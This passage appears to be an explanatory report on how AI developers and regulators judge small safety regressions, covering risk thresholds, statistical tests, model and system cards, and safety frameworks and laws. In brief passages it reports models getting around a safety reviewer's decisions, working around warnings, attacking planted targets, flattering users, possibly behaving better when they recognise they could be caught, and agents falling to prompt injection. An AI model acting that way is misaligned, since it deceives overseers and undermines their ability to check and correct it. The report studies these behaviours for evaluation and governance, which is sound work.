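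A fixed reference can also become too lenient. If the tenth release is three points safer than the reference, the eleventh could lose all of that improvement and still pass. The developer should also compare each candidate with its predecessor, and replace the reference when a fresh test confirms that a later version is clearly safer. The fresh test is needed because luck probably raised the best score among many versions.

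### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit for the most capable models. A *risk threshold* is the maximum acceptable risk. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that costs more than a given sum. A *capability threshold* is an ability that a model must not have without stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through producing a pathogen.

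They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what ultimately matters, but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

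Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that 100 people a year will seriously seek the model's help with one, and that 1% of those who get help will succeed. Without safeguards, the model would add an average of one attack a year. To stay within its limit, the company needs safeguards that fail for at most one in 10,000 of these people, counting all of each person's attempts. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30,000 simulated attackers who each make a sustained effort and fail, which is far harder than testing 30,000 single prompts.

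Later proposals address how to get from a threshold to a test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) suggests that a company turn its risk tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. Each pair consists of a test result that signals danger and the strength that safeguards must have once a model reaches that result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman et al., 2025) advises setting thresholds well short of the point at which the harm becomes intolerable, because tests can underestimate what a model can do.

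### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

In the example above, the 100 people and the 1% are guesses, so the answer is only as reliable as they are. If 0.1% of the people succeeded instead of 1%, the safeguards could fail ten times as often. Critics of quantitative thresholds argue that such a calculation makes a guess look like a measurement. A team that wants to release its model can change one input to get a tolerable rate that permits the release.

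Comparisons with other industries don't remove this difficulty. Aircraft engineers have long records of how often pumps and sensors fail. They also exclude the hardest cases, because the FAA's definition of outside events that affect safety includes lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. Nearly all the worst AI misuse is deliberate, and attackers change tactics when a safeguard works. The NRC also admits that nobody can yet calculate how a nuclear plant's organisation affects its risk.

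One reply is that a developer can't avoid estimating the risk, because releasing a model implies a belief that the risk is low enough. Outsiders can challenge that belief more easily if the developer writes it down. This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but publishing them doesn't make them accurate.

A stronger reply is that some decisions stay the same even when the risk estimate is far off. For the 290 weapon responses, suppose the chance that one leads to an attack is anywhere between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The expected deaths then range from about one a year to more than 10,000. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even its lowest value is about 100 times the yearly harm from the jokes. An evaluator who can't estimate the risk within a factor of 1,000 can still tell which of the two regressions matters more.

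Estimating a change is also easier than estimating a total. The NRC expects fewer disputed assumptions when a plant needs to calculate only the increase in risk, because the change affects only part of the plant's risk model. The relative increase in failures from an old AI model to a new one is also easier to estimate, because it doesn't depend on the number of attackers. But this comparison doesn't work if only the new model can give useful weapons help, because there is no earlier risk to compare with.

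The objection applies most strongly to a rule that permits a release whenever the calculated risk is below some number. It applies much less to using rough estimates to rank harms, choose tests, or block a release that looks dangerous under every reasonable assumption. The FAA and the NRC have far better data, yet neither lets a calculated probability settle a decision by itself.

### The cost of not releasing

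Blocking a release leaves users with the old model's faults. Suppose a candidate adds the 290 offensive jokes a day but also responds better to suicidal users. By the earlier figure, 1.25 million ChatGPT messages a day show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If we assume the old model responds badly to 2% of them and the candidate cuts these failures by 65%, as OpenAI estimated for its 2025 update, there would be 16,250 fewer bad responses a day. A two-week delay would prevent about 4,000 offensive jokes but allow about 230,000 more bad responses to people at risk, so the developer should clearly release the candidate.

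The calculation should also include harm from over-refusal. Someone who asks which painkillers are dangerous together may be hurt if the model refuses because it mistakes the question for a request for poison. These harms are easy to overlook because safety tests mostly count wrong answers and treat refusals as successes. If a candidate model lowers the rate of wrongful refusals by 0.05 percentage points across 10 million daily health questions, 5,000 more people get an answer each day. The benefit depends on whether they could easily have found it elsewhere.

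For severe harms, the comparison depends heavily on guesses about how often a bad response leads to deaths. If one in 100,000 of the bad responses to suicidal users led to a death, the improved model would prevent about 59 deaths a year. The 290 weapon responses would cause 106 deaths under the original guess, but only about 11 if one response in 100 million led to an attack. In that case, a strict cap on weapons help would lead to more deaths on average. A defender of the cap can answer that the suicide estimate has at least some data behind it and the weapons estimate has almost none, so the developer might be underestimating the weapons risk by a factor of 1,000. That is a reason for caution, but blocking the improved model would still mean more deaths by suicide.

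Often the developer can avoid choosing between blocking the release and accepting the added risk. When a proposal comes close to the NRC's limits, the NRC asks the plant to weigh the benefit against the added risk and consider whether it could get the benefit with less risk. A developer could likewise send weapons questions to the old model and everything else to the new one.

How long to delay also depends on whether the developer can repair the model after release. Let *B* be the candidate's daily benefit and *L* the regression's daily harm, and assume a fix takes 14 days. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, releasing now brings 14 days of benefit and 14 days of harm, so it is worthwhile if *B* exceeds *L*. If people download the weights and use the faulty copy for two years, releasing now still brings only 14 extra days of benefit, but it brings 730 days of harm, so *B*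 has to be more than 52 times *L*. This comparison suits only harms that a developer is willing to average. Someone who obtains a weapon recipe keeps it, so a fix after 14 days would not undo that harm even on the developer's own servers.

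## How do developers judge small regressions in their release reports?

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a report on its safety tests, which Google calls a model card and OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card. Some of these reports show the new model doing slightly worse than the old one and briefly explain why the company released it anyway. Google usually says the extra failures weren't serious, while OpenAI usually says the difference could be due to chance or that other safeguards will catch the failures. Any of these can be a good reason, but the reports rarely include enough numbers for a reader to check it.

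### Google's tables of changes

For its content safety tests, Google publishes the change from an earlier model instead of the new model's failure rate. This table combines the results, in percentage points, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026):

| Test | Better if | 3 Flash vs 2.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro vs 3 Pro | 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash |
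|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | lower | −3.1 | +0.10 (non-egregious) | +1.17 |
| Safety in several languages | lower | +0.1 (non-egregious) | +0.11 (non-egregious) | −0.48 |
| Safety with images | lower | −2.3 | −0.33 | no change |
| Tone of refusals | higher | +3.8 | +0.02 | −0.47 |
| Unjustified refusals | lower | −10.4 | −0.08 | +0.84 |

The plus and minus signs are easy to misread. A plus is an improvement for tone but a regression on the safety tests, which count violations of Google's content policies. Google labelled the better direction in each row only in the 3.7 Flash card. In the two earlier cards, it marked improvements in green and regressions in red but described all the numbers as changes "in performance", so a reader who misses the colours could mistake +0.10% for an improvement.

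Google's summaries describe regressions in milder terms than improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.04 points better than its predecessor on average across the three safety tests, and Google DeepMind writes that it "outperforms" that model on safety and tone. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 0.23 points worse by the same calculation, a larger change, but Google DeepMind writes that it "performs similarly". This average is crude because it weights the three tests equally.

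Developers can sometimes defend a rise in violations as a trade-off for refusing fewer harmless requests, but Gemini 3.7 Flash also became worse on unjustified refusals. Its release had other benefits, such as a rise from 48.6% to 65.3% on one test of long programming tasks.

### What a rise of 1.17 points could mean

The rise could be trivial or alarming, depending on numbers that Google leaves out. Three invented tests would all give +1.17:

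| Prompts | Unsafe, old model | Unsafe, new model | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 67 | 25 | 18 |
| 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,270 | 600 | 530 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 130 | 100 | 30 |

In the top row, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. In the middle row, the change is probably real, but failures rise by only 6%. In the bottom row, the change is almost certainly real, and the new model fails more than twice as often as the old one.

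The +0.10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is more likely to be noise. If 5% of the prompts had changed label, Google would have needed about 190,000 prompts for a difference that small to be statistically significant, compared with about 1,400 for +1.17.

Google justifies accepting these regressions by citing human review of the replies. In all three cards, it explains that automated results vary, so people check the flagged content for anything egregious or dangerous. It reports in identical words each time that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious.

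A developer should read the failures behind a small regression, because a reviewer can tell a reworded refusal from a recipe for explosives. But "overwhelmingly" doesn't specify how many serious failures remain. In the bottom row of the invented tests, if 95 of the 100 new failures were false positives or minor, the other five would be egregious. Those five should stop the release if they contained usable weapons instructions, but would hardly matter if they were insults. Google doesn't define "egregious" in these cards, so a reader can't tell which replies it would count.

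The review can also bias the comparison. If reviewers discard the grader's mistakes only from the new model's losses and leave similar mistakes in the old model's count, the new model will look better than it is. A fair review would cover flips in both directions and hide which model wrote each reply, as Kaya's did.

Because the wording never changes, readers also learn little from it about any particular model. The same sentence accompanied a rise of 0.10 points and one of 1.17 points. The two earlier cards label their small regressions "non-egregious", but the label does not appear next to the 1.17-point rise. That may be only a change of format, since the general statement about the review is still there.

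### Pass marks and a moving reference

Among its content tests, Google mentions a pass mark only for child safety. It reports that each of the three models satisfied "required launch thresholds" written by expert teams, but it doesn't give the values. Google DeepMind also explains that it judged Gemini 3 Flash acceptable for deployment because the more capable Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached any of the company's critical capability levels. That argument is about the model's capabilities, so it doesn't help determine whether a 0.1-point rise in policy violations is tolerable.

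Google's choice of comparison model could allow the slow drift described in the previous section. Google DeepMind's list *Model cards* dates the cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026. If each of the three updates had raised violations by 1.17 points, violations would have risen by 3.5 points in total in less than four months, and Google could still have called each model similar to the last. Readers can't check for drift by adding up the changes in the tables, because Google keeps improving its tests and warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable.

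Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon, its October 2026 flagship. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing, evaluation awareness and cheating. According to thezvi, Argon's scores for safety, tone and refusals all improved, so Google had no regression to explain in those areas.

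But thezvi also complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Using two comparison models can be legitimate, since one is more recent and the other belongs to a larger class. But choosing between them after seeing the results can make the new model look better than it is. If all three models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the new model has a one-in-two chance of beating a comparison model chosen beforehand, but a two-in-three chance of beating at least one of the two. Google could avoid the suspicion by reporting both comparisons for every measure.

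### OpenAI's difficult prompts

OpenAI publishes each model's scores. Its main content tests, the Production Benchmarks, use conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models were already close to full marks on the older tests, leaving little room to show progress. Like the GPT-5 tests mentioned earlier, the new tests consist of cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. OpenAI again warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

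Choosing prompts this way can also distort the comparison between two models. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. A tester collects 100 requests on which the old model failed and gives them to both. The old model fails all 100 and the new one fails about one, so the new model looks much safer even though the two are equally safe. The distortion is smaller if the tester collects failures from a third, older model, because then the requests weren't chosen for being ones that either of the two models fails.

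OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where it calls the older models' low scores expected. It used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of those on high-risk biology, while Astra resisted 97.3%. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Astra is more robust but adds that Astra had the advantage of being able to "move last".

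A regression deserves more attention on a test that favours the new model than it would on a neutral one. The Production Benchmarks may favour the new model, and two smaller models that OpenAI released on 22 September 2026 scored slightly lower than their predecessors on parts of them. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on extremism, and GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI says only that the declines are not statistically significant.

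### What "not statistically significant" supports

In a test that combines images with disallowed requests, OpenAI's Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse on hateful content. OpenAI writes that this regression "is not statistically significant", but doesn't give the sample size or the largest drop that the test could have missed.

The width of the 95% intervals in OpenAI's jailbreak results implies roughly 400 prompts in each category, which is a plausible size for the image test too. If the image test had 400 hateful examples and 5% of them changed label between the two models, the minimum detectable effect would be about 3.1 points. The test would then have missed a doubling of unsafe answers from 2% to 4% more than half the time. A non-inferiority test with a margin of one point would need about 3,100 examples.

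If the test was about that size, Astra could still be noticeably worse on hateful images. Whether that should affect the release depends on what the extra failures were. OpenAI doesn't describe them alongside the remark, although it takes only minutes to read a handful of replies.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's position. It tests many categories, and if nothing had changed between two models, about half of the scores would fall by chance. Even a model that is safer overall would probably show a few small declines among many gains.

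However, OpenAI applies the significance test mainly to declines. It reports that GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor in all six tests for users under 18, without saying which gains are significant. Luna scored higher in five of the six and lower on self-harm, and OpenAI comments on significance only for the decline, which it says isn't significant. If OpenAI held gains to the same standard, some of the reported improvements would probably also become "no clear change".

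Statistical significance also doesn't account for every source of error. At Astra's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's decision in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, on a slightly updated test, it did so in 7.3%. If the update caused the difference, a minor revision changed the result by 2.3 percentage points, more than many of the regressions developers have to judge. OpenAI kept the comparison fair by rerunning the old model on the updated test.

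### When the reason is another safeguard

OpenAI describes some declines as regressions rather than attributing them to chance. On a set of cybersecurity conversations, the safety score fell from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.957 for GPT-6 Sol, and from 0.986 to 0.951 between the two Luna models. If the score is the share of safe responses, unsafe responses rose from 1.7% to 4.3% for Sol and from 1.4% to 4.9% for Luna. OpenAI calls these regressions "modest" and points out that refusal is only one layer of protection.

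That defence is weaker than it seems because OpenAI gave the new models the same safeguards as their predecessors. Unless those safeguards catch a larger share of the new failures than of the old ones, about two and a half times as many unsafe responses will get through from Sol as from its predecessor. OpenAI could also argue that the rate after filtering is low enough for this kind of harm, but it would then have to say what rate is too high.

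OpenAI gives a different reason for releasing dots, its always-on agents, with some known vulnerabilities. People hired to attack the agents found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the agents' instructions and retested some of the scenarios. It considers the release appropriate because the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

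OpenAI also tested whether repeated attempts would succeed. It sent 16,600 malicious emails to dots across 100 simulated runs, and none of them succeeded. If the emails are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.02% per email. If emails in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, the test shows only that fewer than about 3% of runs would contain a success.

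OpenAI's severity labels for dots are more useful than "non-egregious" because OpenAI defines them. A high-severity breach involves serious exposure, substantial loss or something comparable. A moderate breach goes beyond the task but has limited consequences, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document. In tests with long sequences of tasks, OpenAI found no high-severity breaches, but it found moderate ones in 8.6% of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. With the definitions, readers can judge whether the rates OpenAI accepted are too high.

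### Anthropic and xAI

Readers need only a count and a total to judge the uncertainty. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, as mentioned earlier, so readers can calculate that the true share was probably between 0.5% and 3.1%. They can't calculate such a range from Google's +1.17. The Claude 2 card is too old to show how Anthropic reports its current models.

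The LessWrong critique compares how well the two companies' current models resist prompt injection. By its account, successful attacks fell roughly fourfold from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 at Anthropic and from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra at OpenAI, but Fable 5.1 is about ten times as resistant as Astra. A report that compares each model only with its predecessor would show similar progress but not the tenfold gap. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* therefore asks the two companies to work together on more measures of this kind.

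Failure rates also depend on which version of a model the developer tests. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers both the model in xAI's consumer apps and the one it sells to businesses. Such versions can have different safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that, in the version for developers, xAI adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the system prompt and filters incoming requests. OpenAI runs its main content tests without the safeguards that its product adds around the model, so its failure rates aren't comparable with those of a company that tests the complete product.

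### Google and OpenAI compared

Google and OpenAI leave out different information:

| | Google's Gemini change tables | OpenAI's GPT-6 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | An earlier model, usually the direct predecessor | The latest version of the predecessor |
| Uncertainty | No intervals or sample sizes | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak prompts, "not statistically significant" for several regressions |
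| Human review | People read flagged replies, but Google gives no counts | OpenAI mentions reviews of individual flags in some agent tests |
| Severity label | "Non-egregious", without a definition | Defined levels for agents' actions |
| Stated threshold | Launch thresholds for child safety, without values | A "safety bar" for the model's behaviour, without a value |

Google and OpenAI could each fill some of their gaps by adopting the other's practice. Google reads the failures but gives no measure of chance error. OpenAI considers chance but doesn't describe the extra failures on hateful images. Neither company gives a number for how much worsening it would accept in these tests. OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds for some dangerous capabilities in biology, so it is willing to set public limits when it measures what a model can do.

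The short summaries that most people read contain even less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra doesn't mention the hateful-image result, but it does say plainly that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. That is a much more serious setback, so OpenAI isn't simply leaving out bad news.

### What critics say

Early complaints were about missing reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics saw as a breach of its public commitments. Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the card's late arrival and missing results suggested Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release. He said Google might instead now be waiting to publish results until a model leaves its "preview" stage. The Argon report is 217 pages long, which addresses much of the complaint about length. In a passage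 that thezvi quotes, Google says it expanded its reporting because fast-advancing capabilities call for more transparency and accountability.

Longer reports don't necessarily explain the decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measurement to a safety claim and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to trust the company's judgement. OpenAI would presumably reply that some details have to stay private. It publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards because the full version could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of a filter, but not the number of hateful images in a test.

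thezvi sees a general move towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the major companies' decisions reasonable so far, but objects that none of them will commit to a rule in advance.

Another criticism is that companies conclude too much from good results. OpenAI has called Astra the most aligned model available, meaning roughly the one that best follows its developers' intentions and rules. The LessWrong critique argues that OpenAI has shown only that Astra did better than Sol on a set of tests, and should say so. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that low rates of cheating aren't the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra is more aligned than Sol "in some real sense". On 9 September,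 six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in a test doesn't show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

The critique even treats one of the best results as a bad sign. In a test with planted targets that the model wasn't supposed to attack, Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The critique argues that a fall of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring, because a sudden drop to zero might mean that Astra has learned to recognise situations in which it would get caught. One objection is that this reasoning would make almost any result bad news. The other tests give mixed support to the critique's interpretation. In a separate test, Astra still worked around warnings in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol, so it doesn't behave perfectly whenever it is being tested. But that test mostly involved low stakes, and a model that hides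 only its serious misconduct could produce the same pattern.

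## What thresholds do company safety frameworks and laws set?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but none now appears to set a maximum failure rate. xAI previously required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, but the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits that limit. The European Union, California and New York don't set a rate either. Under these frameworks and laws, a small rise in harmful answers can usually stop a release only if somebody judges the remaining risk too high.

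### Three kinds of threshold

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A *failure-rate threshold* limits how often a model misbehaves in a test. A *residual-risk threshold* limits the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place.

Suppose the old version of a model answers 1.0% of requests for weapons help and the candidate answers 1.1%, and the two are equally capable in biology. The candidate can't cross a capability threshold that the old version hadn't already crossed. It crosses a failure-rate threshold only if the limit is between 1.0% and 1.1%. Whether it crosses a residual-risk threshold depends on the exposure, the other safeguards, the severity of the harm and how close the old version already was to the limit.

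OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) start from a model's capabilities and then call for a judgement of the remaining risk. xAI (2025) set failure-rate thresholds, but xAI (2026) replaced them with a judgement of remaining risk.

| Rule | Kind of threshold | Maximum failure rate | Could a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% cross it? |
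|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability, then residual risk | None | Only by judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability, then risk weighed against benefit | None | Only by judgement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Capability, then residual risk | None | Only by judgement, and the rise alone doesn't trigger a new capability assessment |
| xAI, December 2025 | Failure rate | Under 5% of restricted queries | No |
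| xAI, June 2026 | Residual risk | None | Only by judgement |
| European Code of Practice | Capability tiers, then residual risk | None | Only if the company's own criteria make it count |
| California and New York laws | Whatever the company has published | None | Only if the company has published a rate |

### OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk

OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI may release such a model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

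OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies this test to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that the safeguards as a whole are sufficient. It doesn't give a pass mark for the jailbreak tests, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if it had refused 90%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI mostly doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

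OpenAI has been rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels it had imagined years earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risk.

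The new framework doesn't appear to have come out by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before public release. OpenAI now has more points at which a rare failure could stop a model, but outsiders still don't know how rare a failure must be for OpenAI to accept it.

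### Anthropic: a strong argument instead of a rate

Anthropic's early policies made stricter written commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The version in force from 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

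For models that could help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% would hardly affect that argument unless the argument was already barely strong enough.

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every model. A public release requires a separate risk analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed. If a candidate is equally capable but refuses slightly less often, Anthropic could therefore leave it out of its risk reports until the next regular one, although it would normally describe the model in a system card.

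One of Anthropic's promises comes closer to a rule against regressions. The company promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first filters it built to block help with such weapons. Using a fixed reference limits drift over successive releases. But the policy doesn't specify a test or a margin for "as robust". The promise also covers only the filters, so a model whose own refusals became less reliable wouldn't break it.

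Anthropic is reluctant to set a maximum failure rate, but it does not object to numbers in general. Elsewhere in the policy, it gives progress at twice the previous rate as one sign that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research.

### Google DeepMind: new assessments follow new capabilities

Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk, and lower *tracked capability levels* for significant risks. In late July, its *Frontier Safety* page listed version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, as the newest.

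A model that reaches none of these levels counts as acceptable under the framework, since it shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm. Such a model could answer every harmful request and still pass, though other Google policies might block its release. If a model has reached a misuse level, Google judges the remaining risk by considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related harm has occurred, and whether similar models with few safeguards are already available.

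To decide whether a later version needs another full capability assessment, Google first looks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", then considers whether the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A version that refuses less often but is no more capable doesn't meet the first condition, so the rule would miss it. Most compressed copies wouldn't meet that condition either, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. Yet in the compression experiments described earlier, refusal rates sometimes fell by tens of percentage points while text quality hardly changed.

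Google could still catch such a drop through its ordinary content tests or by monitoring the model after release. Google also considers a model's tendencies when it assesses misalignment, the possibility that the model might act against its developers' intentions. It can accept a model at the tracked level if it thinks the model is "very unlikely" to have the dangerous tendencies, but it doesn't say what probability that means. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

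### xAI's limits and what happened to them

xAI (2025) announced "quantitative thresholds" in August 2025, and the framework of 30 December 2025 contained two. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in an internal test on biology and chemistry, which xAI had built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

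The limit on restricted queries was a failure-rate threshold, but it would have missed most regressions. A model whose answer rate rose from 0.1% to 4.9% would still have passed, despite being 49 times as likely to answer a restricted query. The limit also offered little protection against retries, since someone making 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 64% of the time.

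xAI attached no sample size or confidence level to the limit. Suppose the test had 200 restricted queries, so that a model could answer nine and pass. A model with a true rate of 7% would pass about one time in ten. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, xAI would have had to accept no more than four answers.

The test conditions matter even more. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that xAI didn't specify whether the one in 20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A model that meets the limit on plain requests might fail badly when users try to trick it. The critique calls the plan "on the right track but not effective" even if xAI meant the limit to apply with jailbreaks.

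xAI also seems to have made an exception as soon as a result was inconvenient. It wrote that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, didn't pose serious concerns because it didn't expect wide use of the model as a general assistant. But the framework had no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes in a passage on that release. It adds that xAI didn't report whether the model had met the one in 20 limit.

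xAI's June 2026 framework no longer includes either number. xAI now applies "risk acceptance criteria" with a "margin of security" and makes an overall judgement based on all the evidence. Releasing an updated model is one of the events that may lead to a smaller round of tests, so xAI could still notice a regression. But readers can no longer check published results against a stated limit.

### The European Code of Practice

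The wording of xAI's new framework largely follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing *systemic risk*.

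Under the Code, a company has to decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and they may also include its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. A company could therefore include "answers fewer than one in 10,000 requests for weapons help" in its criteria, but the Code doesn't set such a rate.

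The company must then add a safety margin to allow for the possibility that its tests missed some of what the model can do, that the model will become more capable after the assessment, or that users will find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI gives an example in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European and Californian requirements. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. As in a non-inferiority test, uncertainty counts against the model. But this example concerns capability and gives no corresponding margin for a failure rate.

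If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards, limit who can use the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. OpenAI similarly won't deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it enough.

OpenAI also promises to record why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. This record is probably the best place in the current rules for a failure rate. If OpenAI had accepted a model because its filters missed fewer than one in 1,000 weapons requests, it could list that rate as a condition. A later test showing two misses in 1,000 would then reopen the decision, even if the model's capabilities hadn't changed.

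Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum failure rate, the Commission couldn't penalise a company just because its model's failure rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. It would have to show that the company had assessed the risk badly or hadn't reduced it enough.

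### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. According to the definition xAI quotes, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

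The law sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't ban releasing a model with a known rare failure. Most small regressions, such as a few more insulting poems, have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A rare failure in which the model gives usable help with a nerve agent might, and then two duties become relevant. The developer must follow its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knows about the failure but claims its model never gives such help could be breaking the law, even though the release itself is legal.

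The duty to follow a published framework can make a voluntary limit legally binding. A developer that promised an answer rate below one in 20 and released a model at one in 15 could face a penalty. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards", so the law may discourage companies from publishing numbers. xAI dropped its limits about six months after SB 53 took effect, though the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason.

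The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A rare failure could have counted as such a risk if it was severe enough, although that version did not specify a failure rate either. The amended law drops the ban and, like California's, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

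### The argument over numerical limits

The main reason to set a number in advance is that outsiders can check whether a model meets it. Critics of xAI could quote the exact limit and ask whether Grok Code Fast 1 had met it, which they couldn't have done with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". This is also why thezvi objects to holistic assessments.

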